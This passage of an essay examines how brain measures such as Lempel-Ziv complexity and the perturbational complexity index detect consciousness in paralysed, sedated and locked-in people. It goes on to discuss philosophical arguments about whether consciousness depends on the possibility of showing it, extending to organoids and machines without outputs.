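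They cut the recordings into five-second segments and trained a program on five volunteers at a time, using only the first and third states, as researchers normally do when developing such measures. They then used the program to label all three states in the sixth volunteer.

| Measure | Awake, able to move: labelled aware | Awake, paralysed: labelled aware | Sedated, paralysed: labelled aware |
|---|---|---|---|
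| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gamma power | 100% | 1% | 4% |
| Spectral exponent, 20–40 cycles a second | 100% | 15% | 2% |
| Spectral exponent, 1–20 cycles a second | 89% | 80% | 4% |
| Alpha power | 98% | 93% | 7% |

Lempel-Ziv complexity failed on every segment from people who were awake and paralysed (the middle column), although it was almost perfect in the other conditions. Its average value fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when the volunteers were paralysed and to 0.55 when they were also sedated, so paralysis alone accounted for about three-quarters of the total drop. The drop was largest at electrodes near major muscles. Muscle activity is fast and irregular, which makes a recording harder to compress. The two versions of the spectral exponent also point to muscle activity as the cause, since the one that used higher frequencies, where muscle activity is strongest, did far worse.

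The program still confused the two states even when the researchers included awake, paralysed people in its training. Lowering the threshold for complexity may therefore not solve the problem, although the awake volunteers still scored slightly higher than the sedated ones.

Alpha power did best, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 44 to 97 per cent. The volunteers supplied 282 segments in this state, but segments from the same person are much alike, so the effective sample is six people. A more basic problem is that alpha power may track propofol rather than awareness. Paralysis hardly changed it and propofol increased it, but propofol often has that effect, and some patients under other anaesthetics show no alpha at all. The sedated volunteers, unlike the awake ones, had received propofol and were presumably unaware, so a program that had learned only to detect propofol would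 have scored just as well.

Halder and colleagues acknowledge this and say there is no obvious theoretical reason why alpha should matter for awareness. In a wider search of 55 measures, power between 1 and 20 cycles a second did slightly better than alpha, but they say this too needs testing with other anaesthetics. With so many measures and only six people, the best result is also likely to be partly luck.

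Their other main limitation is that they could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unaware. They had to release the cuff before giving propofol, so the volunteers could no longer signal. The doses were meant for deep sedation, not surgery, and staff had to keep increasing one man's dose because he showed signs of being too lightly sedated. The volunteers' failure to remember this period does not prove that they were unaware during it. This limitation weakens the claims for alpha, which depend on the third state, but not the finding about Lempel-Ziv complexity, because the volunteers were certainly awake in the second state.

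The results appeared in a preprint, *The effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures of awareness*, before Halder and colleagues published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2026.

### The response to a magnetic pulse

A different kind of measure stimulates the brain and records how it reacts. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which they calculate in four steps:

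1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse through the skull and sets off activity in the cortex underneath. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more and average the responses.
2. From 60 scalp electrodes, they estimate which parts of the cortex responded during the first 300 milliseconds, and when. They record this as a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and put a 1 where there was a significant response and a 0 where there was none.
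3. They compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv method.
4. They adjust the result for the proportion of 1s and 0s, so that a response does not score higher just because it is larger.

PCI is based on a theory that consciousness requires the brain's parts to influence one another (integration) while each does something different (differentiation). If the pulse affects only the area under the coil, the grid is mostly blank and compresses easily. If the pulse sets off one large wave that makes every area do the same thing, the grid is full but repetitive, so it also compresses easily. PCI is high only when the activity spreads widely and areas respond differently from one another.

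Among 32 healthy people, PCI ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 when they were awake. In the 24 also tested in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Two locked-in patients who could communicate only with their eyes scored 0.51 to 0.62, which suggests that the index does not depend on being able to move most of the body. PCI should also be less sensitive to muscle activity than ordinary EEG measures, because averaging tends to cancel out muscle activity unrelated to the pulse. Both Casali and colleagues and Halder and colleagues expect this, but neither team tested PCI in awake people under complete neuromuscular block.

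The original comparison still had the other half of the design problem, because Casali and colleagues treated anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious once they stopped responding to mild shaking. They wrote that consciousness was "unambiguously lost" in anaesthesia, deep sleep and the vegetative state. But people woken from sleep or sedation often describe experiences, and some patients diagnosed as vegetative can follow commands. The low scores might therefore have reflected a loss of responsiveness rather than a loss of consciousness. Casali and colleagues recognised that PCI needed testing in people who were unresponsive but conscious, and suggested doing so during dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia.

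### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues gave 18 healthy volunteers one of the three drugs each until they no longer reacted to any stimulus. The researchers then measured PCI and, after the volunteers woke, asked them what they had experienced.

| Drug | Average PCI awake | Average PCI unresponsive (range) | Volunteers who later reported dreams |
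|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

Under propofol, the response to the pulse stayed near the coil and soon faded. Under xenon, it spread across the cortex as one large, uniform wave. Under ketamine, it looked much like the waking response. The volunteers given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room.

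All 18 were equally unresponsive, so responsiveness cannot explain the difference in PCI. The result is also more persuasive because Casali and colleagues had proposed the test two years earlier, and its outcome could have been evidence against the index.

The researchers relied on the later reports to decide who had been conscious. They warned that people may forget dreams or make them up on waking, but thought neither was likely here. The volunteers were healthy, had received only one drug and were questioned within minutes of recovering. The ketamine dreams had a clear story, the volunteers gave the same account an hour later, and the four who also hallucinated as they woke could tell the hallucinations from the dreams.

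These are good reasons to believe that the ketamine volunteers dreamed, but weaker reasons to believe that the other 12 experienced nothing, because propofol can leave even healthy people with no memory to report. One volunteer given xenon had the impression of having felt something just before waking but could not recall what.

Everyone who received ketamine reported dreams and nobody else did, so the reports cannot show whether PCI was tracking experience or some other effect of ketamine on the cortex. Comparing people who report experience with people who do not, under the same drug or in the same stage of sleep, would be more informative. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* takes this approach to dreams under propofol, and *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* uses it to compare responses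 to magnetic pulses within that kind of sleep.

### PCI in unresponsive patients

Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a threshold for PCI before using the measure on patients whose consciousness was in doubt. They started with 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could report whether they had been conscious, either at the time or after waking. One threshold separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. This was partly because the researchers chose the threshold to fit this group, but no threshold could have separated the cases perfectly if their scores had overlapped.

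Among patients with disorders of consciousness, 94.7 per cent of those in the minimally conscious state scored above the cutoff, as did 9 of the 43 with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

*Covert consciousness* (Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PCI missed 5 per cent of minimally conscious patients, while command-following tests missed 62 per cent of patients who were able to follow commands. If PCI missed only 5 per cent of conscious patients and gave no false alarms, a low score would reduce a 50 per cent chance of consciousness to about 5 per cent, whereas a failed command-following test would reduce it only to 39 per cent. But the two miss rates come from different groups of patients. The patients in the PCI group also showed some sign of awareness at the bedside, and PCI may miss more of those who show none.

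Aubinet and colleagues also note that PCI is high in about 20 per cent of unresponsive patients, close to the proportion who follow commands in a scanner. The similar proportions are little help in judging whether the tests identify the same patients. If each test picked out 20 of the same 100 patients, the two groups could be identical or have nobody in common, and by chance alone they would share only about four people. Aubinet and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how far the two groups overlap.

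### Calibration by report

Each of these measures depends at some point on people having said or signalled whether they were conscious. If those reports are systematically wrong, the measure can be wrong in the same way and still appear accurate.

Suppose researchers test two indices on 100 awake volunteers and 100 anaesthetised ones. None of the anaesthetised volunteers remembers anything, but 20 had dreams they forgot. The first index is high in all the awake volunteers and low in all the anaesthetised ones, so it matches the reports perfectly but misses 20 of the 120 conscious people. The second index is high only in the awake volunteers and the 20 dreamers, so it classifies everyone correctly. Judged by the reports, however, it has a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The researchers would probably prefer the first index, or raise the threshold of the second until it also missed the dreamers.

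Nobody knows whether this has happened with PCI, but the uncertainty in the original reports is easily lost. Sarasso and colleagues wrote that the volunteers given propofol or xenon reported no conscious experience "and/or no recall", which are different things. *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, which tests another measure on people given these drugs, likewise describes them as having no memory of the period or being unable to recall any experience. Yet *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* treats reports after waking as the "ground truth" about who was conscious, so a volunteer who answered "I don't remember" is counted as having been unconscious.

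The reports used to set a threshold also come only from people who can form memories, wake up and communicate. Patients with extensive brain damage may have a kind of consciousness that produces a lower PCI than any seen in people who can report, and a cerebral hemisphere surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain can never report. In such cases, researchers have to assume that a threshold from other people still applies.

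### Whether agreement can correct reports

Defenders of brain measures can reply that a measure may become more reliable than the standard researchers first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Once several kinds of thermometer gave closely matching readings, people could use them to correct the sense of touch, such as when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice. If several brain measures indicated that a person had been conscious, but the person later reported no experience, researchers might similarly conclude that the person had forgotten it.

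The reply is right in principle. Doctors already reason this way when they trust a patient's hand squeeze during surgery over the patient's later report of remembering nothing.

But agreement is useful only if the measures are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three measures each missed 20 per cent of conscious people and their errors were independent, all three would miss less than 1 per cent of conscious people. If their errors had a single shared cause, all three would miss the same 20 per cent, so the second and third measures would add nothing.

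Halder and colleagues' results show that several measures can agree and still be wrong. Lempel-Ziv complexity, gamma power and two other measures each labelled at least 96 per cent of the segments from awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. Anyone relying on that agreement would have been almost certain that the volunteers were unconscious, but all four measures were sensitive to muscle activity. The researchers discovered the mistake only because they knew from the drug's action and the volunteers' hand signals that the volunteers were awake.

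Measures can also agree because researchers developed them on the same people. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, tested the spectral exponent on volunteers given propofol, xenon or ketamine. According to *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a 2026 review, they used the same recordings as Sarasso and colleagues. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity* also reused published recordings of people given these three drugs. If a volunteer given xenon had dreamed and forgotten it, researchers would have counted each measure as correct for classing that volunteer as unconscious.

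Measures that disagree raise a different problem. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* describes volunteers who took enough ketamine to cause a psychedelic state but not enough to anaesthetise them. The complexity of their ordinary EEG rose above its normal waking level, while PCI did not change. The researchers suggest that EEG complexity may reflect what people experience, and PCI their capacity to experience anything. This is plausible, especially as EEG complexity also fell when the volunteers closed their eyes, which does not make anyone less conscious. But the researchers could relate the EEG to experience only because the volunteers could describe their experiences.

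A fairer test of the reply would use measures that work in different ways and could give conflicting results. Researchers could combine PCI with the isolated forearm technique during surgery and interview the patients afterwards. There should be enough time, because the cuff can stay on for about twenty minutes, and the 150 to 200 pulses that Sarasso and colleagues used, about two seconds apart, take five to eight. If PCI were high in the patients who squeezed and later remembered nothing, and low in most of those who did not squeeze, it would have detected experience that the interviews missed. If PCI were low in patients who were clearly answering questions, its threshold would be wrong, however well it matched what people said after waking.

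Even a good result would apply most directly to people with healthy brains. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be inaccurate if the pulse lands on damaged cortex. In someone with advanced ALS whose brain has begun to shrink, a low score might mean either that the person has lost consciousness or that the cortex under the coil can no longer pass the pulse on.

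## Whether consciousness depends on the possibility of showing it

Researchers calibrate brain measures on people who could say, at some point, whether they had been conscious. Nobody can calibrate a measure on a being that could never say, and some philosophers doubt that such a being could be conscious at all. It is easy to run together three claims about this:

1. The behaviour claim: a being is conscious only while it is behaving in a way that shows it.
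2. The route claim: a being is conscious only if its experience could, in some possible conditions, affect something that observers can read.
3. The independence claim: a being can be conscious even if nothing could ever bring its experience to light.

Scott Smith was awake while curare completely paralysed him, so consciousness does not require behaviour at the time. His case leaves open whether consciousness requires some possibility of showing it, because he dictated what he had noticed after neostigmine reversed the block.

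McGinn (2023), in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, calls paralysis a clear and strong objection to the idea that the mind consists of behaviour. He adds that a conscious being might never have moved, never move in future and have no disposition to move. This claim goes well beyond the medical evidence, because all the volunteers and patients had moved before they were paralysed, and the ones we know to have been conscious found some way to answer, during the paralysis or afterwards.

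### Being disposed to answer

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes the logical behaviourism of the 1930s as the view that all talk about mental events translates into talk about actual or potential behaviour. Including potential behaviour allows for people who keep their feelings to themselves, so these behaviourists did not hold the behaviour claim. As an article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy points out, someone may be disposed to behave in a certain way without ever doing so.

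Philosophers often explain dispositions with the example of a fragile glass, which would break if struck. A glass packed in thick foam will not break when struck, but it is still fragile because the foam has not changed the glass. A paralysing drug is like the foam because it leaves the brain as it was. A totally paralysed person who hears "squeeze my hand" and tries to obey is therefore still disposed to squeeze, and would do so if the drug wore off.

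In the isolated forearm technique, a cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, and some patients squeeze that hand when asked. This comes close to direct evidence that totally paralysed people can still be disposed to answer, since it would be strange to say that the same patients would have had no such disposition without the cuff.

The reply also covers harder cases, though less convincingly. Nobody can restore the fibres cut by a brainstem stroke, but brain recordings can bypass them. The man with ALS needed an implant, a computer and weeks of training to spell out messages. If that counts as a route, the route claim fits every patient found to be conscious, but it could hardly fail to, since nobody can find out that a patient is conscious without a route.

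Functionalism, the main successor to behaviourism, accounts for consciousness in paralysed people more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists identify a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Paralysis cuts only the link to behaviour. A locked-in patient's pain still comes from an injury and still makes the patient want it to stop.

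McGinn thinks the objection returns in another form, because a mental state might also lose its usual effects on other mental states. He calls this mental paralysis. No medical case supports it the way Smith's supports the original objection. A person whose pain led to no wish, thought or memory could not report it afterwards. Even Dennett's imaginary patient, who receives curare and a drug that later erases the memory of surgery, is not mentally paralysed, because the patient still dreads the next cut during the operation.

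### People who never show pain

Putnam thought that behaviourists had confused pain with its effects. He compared the word "pain" with "polio". Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio, and they could also have found polio in someone with no symptoms. "Polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms. Similarly, pain is what normally causes people to wince and groan, so someone can be in pain without doing either.

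To show that people could be in pain without the usual behaviour, Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who suppress every involuntary sign of pain for ideological reasons. They will say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony, but they never wince, cry or sweat. Because a behaviourist might object that their children still cry, Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born with the adults' beliefs and self-control.

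Then one adult abandons the code. He begins to wince and cry out, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist now has to say that this one convert has made it proper to attribute pain to the whole species, and that it would have been improper if he had never lived, although everyone else would have felt exactly the same. Putnam finds this absurd. A patient who recovers from total paralysis is much like the convert, because the patient's report is also evidence about others who never gave one.

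Putnam's "super-super-spartans" will not admit to being in pain, and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that this would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that, if the story is coherent, nothing about a person's behaviour follows from the statement that they are in pain, not even about what they would normally or probably do.

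The story is an effective objection to a claim about what people in pain normally do, but a much weaker one to a claim about what they are disposed to do. A man who fears he will scream is plainly disposed to scream, and only a stronger wish stops him. A paralysed patient may want to cry out but be physically unable to. In both cases the pain would show if the obstacle were removed.

Putnam has a good objection to defining pain by such dispositions. He points out that pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and attitudes. To say when the super-super-spartan would scream, a behaviourist has to mention what the spartan believes and wants, so the definition of one mental state depends on others. This is a serious problem for translating mental talk into behavioural talk, but not for the route claim, which sets a condition on being in pain without defining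 pain.

Putnam argues that scientists could discover a super-super-spartan's pain by examining the brain, although behaviour alone would not distinguish a super-super-spartan from someone who had never felt pain. This is his answer to a behaviourist who might object that the story is untestable. Finding the electrical activity that accompanies pain in ordinary people would not be enough, because that activity might not be linked to pain in the same way in super-super-spartans.

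He therefore imagines that human brains give off "V-waves", which scientists have learned to decode into unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' V-waves into coherent English about pain, chance could not explain it, and the only likely explanation would be that they were having those thoughts. Scientists reason in a similar way when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, without testing cadmium there. The conclusion could still be wrong. If scientists found another kind of wave that decoded into jokes about how the V-waves had fooled scientists, they would have to reconsider.

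The messages from the man with ALS are persuasive for the same reason, although he chose to send them, whereas V-waves would reveal the super-super-spartans' pain against their will. In both cases, brain signals provide a way to show consciousness. Putnam's argument therefore shows that pain does not require behaviour, but it does not refute the claim that consciousness requires some possible way of showing it.

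### Beings with nothing to move

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, imagines beings without even a disposition to behave. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground on another planet, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, but they have never had any bodily means of acting, so they have no blocked ability that could be restored.

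In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan says that Strawson uses "action" to mean overt public behaviour and thinks it makes sense to separate desires from dispositions to act. A defender of dispositions can reply that a Weather Watcher who wanted sunshine would bring it about if it were able to. Milligan objects that if such broad conditions can trigger a disposition, then anyone who wants anything has a disposition to bring it about, whatever else is true of them. This makes the reply trivial, which is the only reason it is safe from counterexamples.

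The same worry applies to statements about paralysed patients. Saying that a patient would answer if the drug wore off is informative, because the drug can wear off while her brain stays as it is. The Weather Watcher, however, would need a mouth, nerves to move it and a brain region to control the nerves. Adding these would make it a partly new creature, and what it said would depend on how the builders had connected the parts.

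Patients with brain injuries fall somewhere between these examples, and there is no obvious point at which removing an obstacle becomes adding an ability. Restoring the fibres through the pons would not change the cortex, but a patient who has lost the connection between the thalamus and the motor cortex would need a repair inside the brain.

It would therefore be odd for consciousness to depend on a disposition to behave. Suppose surgeons could disconnect a person's motor system one piece at a time, starting at the muscles and working inwards. The volunteers' reports show that people stay conscious without working muscles, and locked-in patients' answers show that they can stay conscious without most of the fibres through the pons. If experience ended at some later cut, the most likely explanation would be that the lost tissue had helped to produce it. It would be much stranger if experience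 ended merely because the person could no longer show it.

The Weather Watchers still do not prove the independence claim. Strawson stipulates that they feel and hope, and a critic can say that he has unknowingly described something impossible. His description also leaves open the possibility that scientists might try to decode a Weather Watcher's thoughts from its brain, as Putnam's scientists decode V-waves. Their task would be much harder, because no Weather Watcher has ever been able to tell anyone whether a decoded thought was right.

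### Wittgenstein and the possibility of an encounter

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say something has sensations, or is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one. A totally paralysed patient is a living human being and so meets this condition.

Murray Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a paper mainly about AI chatbots, starts from this remark. Shanahan connects it with Wittgenstein's argument that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use. If only the speaker could ever judge whether the word applied, using it correctly would be no different from seeming to use it correctly. Words such as "pain" have meaning because people can correct one another's use of them by referring to what they can all observe.

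Norman Malcolm had used similar ideas to argue that telling a dream does not verify an experience during sleep. Shanahan's version is more permissive, because he counts brains among the things people can observe. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) also rejects the common reading of Wittgenstein as a behaviourist, and describes Wittgenstein's later philosophy as a method that exposes confusions in language without making claims of its own.

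For beings less like us, Shanahan proposes the condition that people must be able, at least in principle, to "engineer an encounter" with the being. This means putting themselves in a position to interact with it based on the purposes they see in its behaviour. To encounter an octopus this way, for example, a person needs a wetsuit and scuba gear.

His harder example is a featureless white cube of alien origin that people find on the moon. It does nothing visible but has a distinctive pattern of heat. After much study, scientists work out that it is running a computation made up of two interacting processes. One simulates a world of objects in space, and the other controls one of those objects as if it were a body. Engineers then find a way to add an object to the simulated world and control it from outside, so that a human can meet the agent in the cube.

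People who met the agent could watch it and interact with it, as a diver can with an octopus, and argue about what they saw, but this would not settle whether it was conscious. Before the engineers succeeded, anyone looking at the cube would have seen no more sign of purpose than in a totally paralysed patient. But the agent was acting in its own world all along, whereas the patient shares our world and cannot act in it.

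Shanahan knows that people raise locked-in syndrome, brains in vats, uploaded minds and people in sensory deprivation tanks as counterexamples to his view. He answers that an encounter is possible in every case. Someone can drag the person out of the tank, and "the locked-in patient can be cured".

People often recover from Guillain–Barré syndrome, but no treatment restores the motor neurons lost in ALS. Since medicine cannot cure many patients, Shanahan must mean that a cure is possible in principle. His condition is then a version of the route claim, and he too has to say how much a cure may change before it counts as adding a new ability.

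Later in the same paper, Shanahan treats locked-in patients as an edge case. He cites the experiment in which Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues communicated with a patient through a brain scanner, and asks whether such an exchange is an encounter, given that the patient does not physically interact with the world that patient and clinician share. He says philosophers should not stipulate the answer. This is compatible with what he says about a cure, because a patient could qualify through a possible cure even if the exchange in the scanner did not count as an encounter.

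But it would be odd not to count the session as an encounter. The patient listened to another person's question about his family and told that person the answer. Requiring him to move a finger as well would make an encounter depend more on muscles than on what two people can share.

Shanahan's most extreme case is an entity whose behaviour is evidently complex but unintelligible to the best scientists and scholars. He thinks the language of consciousness does not apply to it at all, so there is no hidden fact about whether it is conscious. Many people would disagree and say that it might be conscious in some way that humans can never know. In his 2025 paper, Shanahan imagines a chart of human-likeness against capacity for consciousness, and says that if the entity belongs on it anywhere, it belongs "down there with the brick". He admits that the chart is philosophically problematic and says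 he uses it only for rhetorical purposes.

No patient is inscrutable in this sense, because a totally paralysed person has a human brain, a language and a life that other people remember. Shanahan's denial of hidden facts is therefore no reason to doubt that such a person may be awake, but it directly contradicts the independence claim.

### The realist reply

Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers are realists about experience, which means they think there are facts about it even if no one else can discover them. Shanahan quotes both as examples of the view he rejects. Nagel argued in 1974 that thinking about what it is like to be a bat leads us to conclude that there are facts no human language can express. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that even if we knew everything physical about other creatures, we would not know for certain that they were conscious. He thought each of us does know from immediate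 experience that we ourselves are conscious.

Strawson is equally firm that a being either is or is not capable of experience at a given moment, "whatever we can or cannot know about the matter". Any experience counts, however faint, just as any number greater than zero is positive, however small. He considers this very plausible but offers little argument for it.

Shanahan thinks realists are still influenced by dualism, because they think of experience as private and hidden behind what people can observe. The label does not fit Strawson very well, since he assumes that every being with a mind is physical. Shanahan also uses "dualism" so broadly that it covers behaviourism, functionalism and the view that mental states are brain states. He needs the argument about language to show that the realists are wrong.

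Putnam had already drawn a distinction that weakens that argument. People could not have come to talk about pain as they do if nobody had ever winced or cried out, but it does not follow that nobody could have been in pain without such behaviour. Similarly, scientists would never have introduced the word "dinosaur" without fossils, but some species of dinosaur presumably left none.

A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that we understand what it means for there to have been a dinosaur that left no fossils, because we know what dinosaurs were like from the fossils of others. On this view, we have no comparable idea of what it would mean for a completely inscrutable entity to have experiences. The reply is reasonable for such an entity, but it weakens the more a being resembles people who can speak. It fails for a paralysed patient, because volunteers have told us what it is like to be awake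 and unable to move.

Shanahan also writes that if people converge on an answer about whether some unfamiliar being is conscious, "there is no more to the truth of the matter than that". This claim is harder to apply to patients, because examiners agreed that Juan Torres was vegetative during a week that he later partly remembered.

Shanahan can answer that the examiners' agreement was provisional, and that the correct account of that week is the one people give now that they have the memory test results. This is a good answer for Torres, who recovered, but it is less helpful for a patient who dies before anyone can find out whether they were conscious.

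### Two patients on day 20

Two hypothetical patients are exactly alike in brain and body and lie in identical rooms in different hospitals. Both have been totally paralysed since day 10, and nobody has tested their brains. On day 20, a doctor at each bedside tells a colleague the same story about a holiday ruined by wasps. Everything else in the two rooms is the same until day 30, when a power failure stops one patient's ventilator and that patient dies. The other patient recovers and repeats the story about the wasps, which nobody has mentioned since day 20.

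The survivor could not have learned the story elsewhere, so the report is strong evidence that the survivor was conscious on day 20. The argument about the other patient goes like this:

1. The survivor was conscious on day 20.
2. On day 20, the patient who later died had the same kind of brain and body, in the same condition, with the same past and surroundings.
3. Whether a person is conscious at a given time depends only on such things, up to and including that time.
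4. Therefore the patient who died was also conscious on day 20.

The different views give these answers:

| View | The survivor on day 20 | The patient who died, on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness requires behaviour at the time | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| Only a later report makes it true that someone was conscious | Conscious | Not conscious, or no fact either way |
| Consciousness requires a disposition to respond | Conscious | Conscious, because the disposition was the same |
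| Ascribing consciousness requires a possible encounter | Conscious | Conscious, because a cure was just as possible |
| Experience is a fact whatever anyone can know | Conscious | Conscious |

Anyone who requires behaviour at the time has to reject the survivor's report of hearing the story. If only a later report can make it true that someone heard the story, a power failure on day 30 can determine whether they heard it on day 20. The dispositional view avoids both problems because it requires neither behaviour at the time nor a later report. The patient who died was disposed to answer on day 20 even though nobody ever removed the obstacle, just as a fragile glass is fragile even if it melts in a fire before anything strikes it.

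Realists reach the same verdict, although Chalmers would add that nobody can be certain of it, because he thinks even complete physical knowledge of another person would not make us certain about their experience. The same doubt would apply to the survivor, so it is no reason to treat the two patients differently.

Suppose the survivor had never existed. Realists and dispositionalists would say the same about the patient who died. The answer is also the same on Shanahan's condition about encounters, because a cure would still have been possible in principle. But everyone who knew the patient might have agreed that the patient was unconscious, and nobody would ever have had a reason to change their mind. If the truth were only a matter of their agreement, they would have been right. That cannot be correct, because whether this patient heard the story on day 20 does not depend on whether someone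 in another hospital survived.

Shanahan could avoid this conclusion. He says that the way we use the word "true" already implies that truth is more than how we use words, so he could say that everyone at the hospital was mistaken. He would then accept that there was a fact about the patient's experience that nobody found out. He could still deny that there are facts about experience that nobody could have found out, which is his main disagreement with the realists.

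An earlier example of Shanahan's also suggests that an experience can matter without leaving a report. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines offering a man 10,000 dollars to undergo torture while a digital simulation temporarily takes over the work of his brain. The man's own theory implies that the simulation would feel nothing, and the experimenters promise to erase every memory of the torture. Shanahan bets that nobody would accept. If he is right, people facing torture are not reassured by knowing that they won't remember it. The simulated man screams, however, so this is not an example of hidden experience.

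No two patients are exactly alike, and survivors tend to be younger than those who die. A survivor's report is therefore only indirect evidence about someone who died, and it is weaker the more the two patients differed in injuries, drugs and general health.

### Undetected and undetectable experience

Nobody detected what the dead patient experienced on day 20, although it could have been detected. An EEG might have picked up a response to an instruction, or an implant might have let the patient spell. Late discoveries of consciousness in real patients are strong evidence that experience can go undetected in this way. A person can be conscious before observers have any evidence of it, even if they could have obtained that evidence with the methods of their time.

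A person with total locked-in syndrome in 1850 could not have answered through an EEG, a scanner or an implant, because none existed. If that person's brain worked as well as that of the man who asked for soup, the person was presumably just as conscious. Implants gave people like him a way to answer but did not make them conscious.

Some people have probably been conscious while totally paralysed and died without anyone finding out. If Jake Haendel had died as his doctors expected, nobody would have learned that he had been listening to them.

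But doctors' frequent mistakes about silent patients are not evidence that some silent beings have experiences nobody could ever discover. In every known case, observers eventually found the experience, through a recovered voice, a hand movement or a brain signal. Similarly, astronomers' regular discoveries of new comets are a good reason to expect that there are more to find, but no reason to believe that some are impossible to find.

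The known cases do not count against undetectable experience either. Nobody will have recorded an example whether or not it exists, so the absence of examples should not change anyone's opinion. The independence claim has to rest on philosophical arguments such as Strawson's and Putnam's. Those arguments are most convincing for beings much like us, and these are also the beings whose experience someone is most likely to find a way to detect.

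## Isolated brains, organoids and machines without outputs

Some living tissue is more cut off than any paralysed patient. Researchers have kept pigs' brains partly working outside the skull, surgeons leave disconnected cortex alive inside children's heads, and laboratories grow small pieces of human brain tissue from stem cells. It is tempting to argue from paralysed people to cases like these:

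1. Some people who can produce no output are conscious.
2. This system can produce no output.
3. Therefore its lack of output is no evidence that it is unconscious.
4. Therefore it may well be conscious.

The third step holds only when a conscious being would probably have responded, because otherwise silence is not evidence of unconsciousness. If a person with working muscles ignores their name, a loud noise and a hard pinch, they are probably unaware of all three. People given a paralysing drug stay still whether or not they are awake, so their stillness is not evidence either way.

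The fourth step does not follow. Uninformative silence doesn't change the probability that something is conscious. If doctors had good reason to put a patient's chance of being conscious at 90 per cent, it stays at 90 per cent, and something with a one-in-a-million chance keeps that chance. Paralysed people give us a reason to reject one argument against consciousness in silent systems, but any argument for it must rest on something else.

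The paralysed volunteers had interacted with the world for decades and could still hear and feel, so their reports also cannot show whether a system that has never interacted with anything is conscious. According to some theories, consciousness requires a body and an environment. On those theories, a system without inputs or outputs may lack something necessary for consciousness, and not just a way to show it.

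### What supports the inference for a paralysed person

Observers have much more evidence about a totally paralysed person than the person's silence. The person has a human brain that has produced experience before. Doctors often know what is blocking the output and whether it spares the cortex. Other people in the same state have recovered and described it. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, note that some patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed, though many are confused afterwards or remember nothing. The person's output may also return, which would not make them any more conscious now but would let someone check whether they had been.

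| System | Brain of a known kind | Conscious past | Known blockage | Others later reported | Way back to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally paralysed person | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, for some causes | Sometimes |
| Brain kept working outside the skull | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None at present |
| Surgically disconnected hemisphere | Part of one, usually damaged | As part of a whole brain | Yes | No | None at present |
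| Brain organoid | Only partly | No | Nothing to block | No | Electrodes can give it signals to send, but no language |
| Program running without output | No | None known | Yes | No | Easy |
| Chatbot | No | None known | None | Its reports are themselves in dispute | Already has output |

Losing one or two of these supports need not change the conclusion. Even if everyone with advanced ALS died without regaining any output, it would be reasonable to think many of them had been conscious, because they had human brains and had been conscious a few months earlier. An organoid lacks nearly all of these supports, so concluding that it was conscious would require a different argument.

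### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that sensory input does not shape and motor output cannot express. People with total locked-in syndrome do not usually fit this definition, because they can hear what others say. Researchers can therefore give them instructions, such as to imagine playing tennis, that could not reach an island of awareness.

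The case for taking islands of awareness seriously starts from partial disconnection. People who lose their sight can still have visual dreams and hallucinations, so experience can continue without its usual input. Locked-in patients remain conscious despite losing most motor output, and people can dream under ketamine while almost completely disconnected from their surroundings. Bayne and colleagues ask whether experience could also survive complete and permanent disconnection.

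The difficulty is that in every known case the brain could be reconnected, which is how anyone found out about the experience. Bayne and colleagues recognise this and present islands of awareness as a possibility to investigate. Most theories of consciousness place its physical basis entirely inside the brain and therefore allow for such islands, though they disagree about which brain activity would be enough. Theories that include the body and surroundings in that basis do not allow for them.

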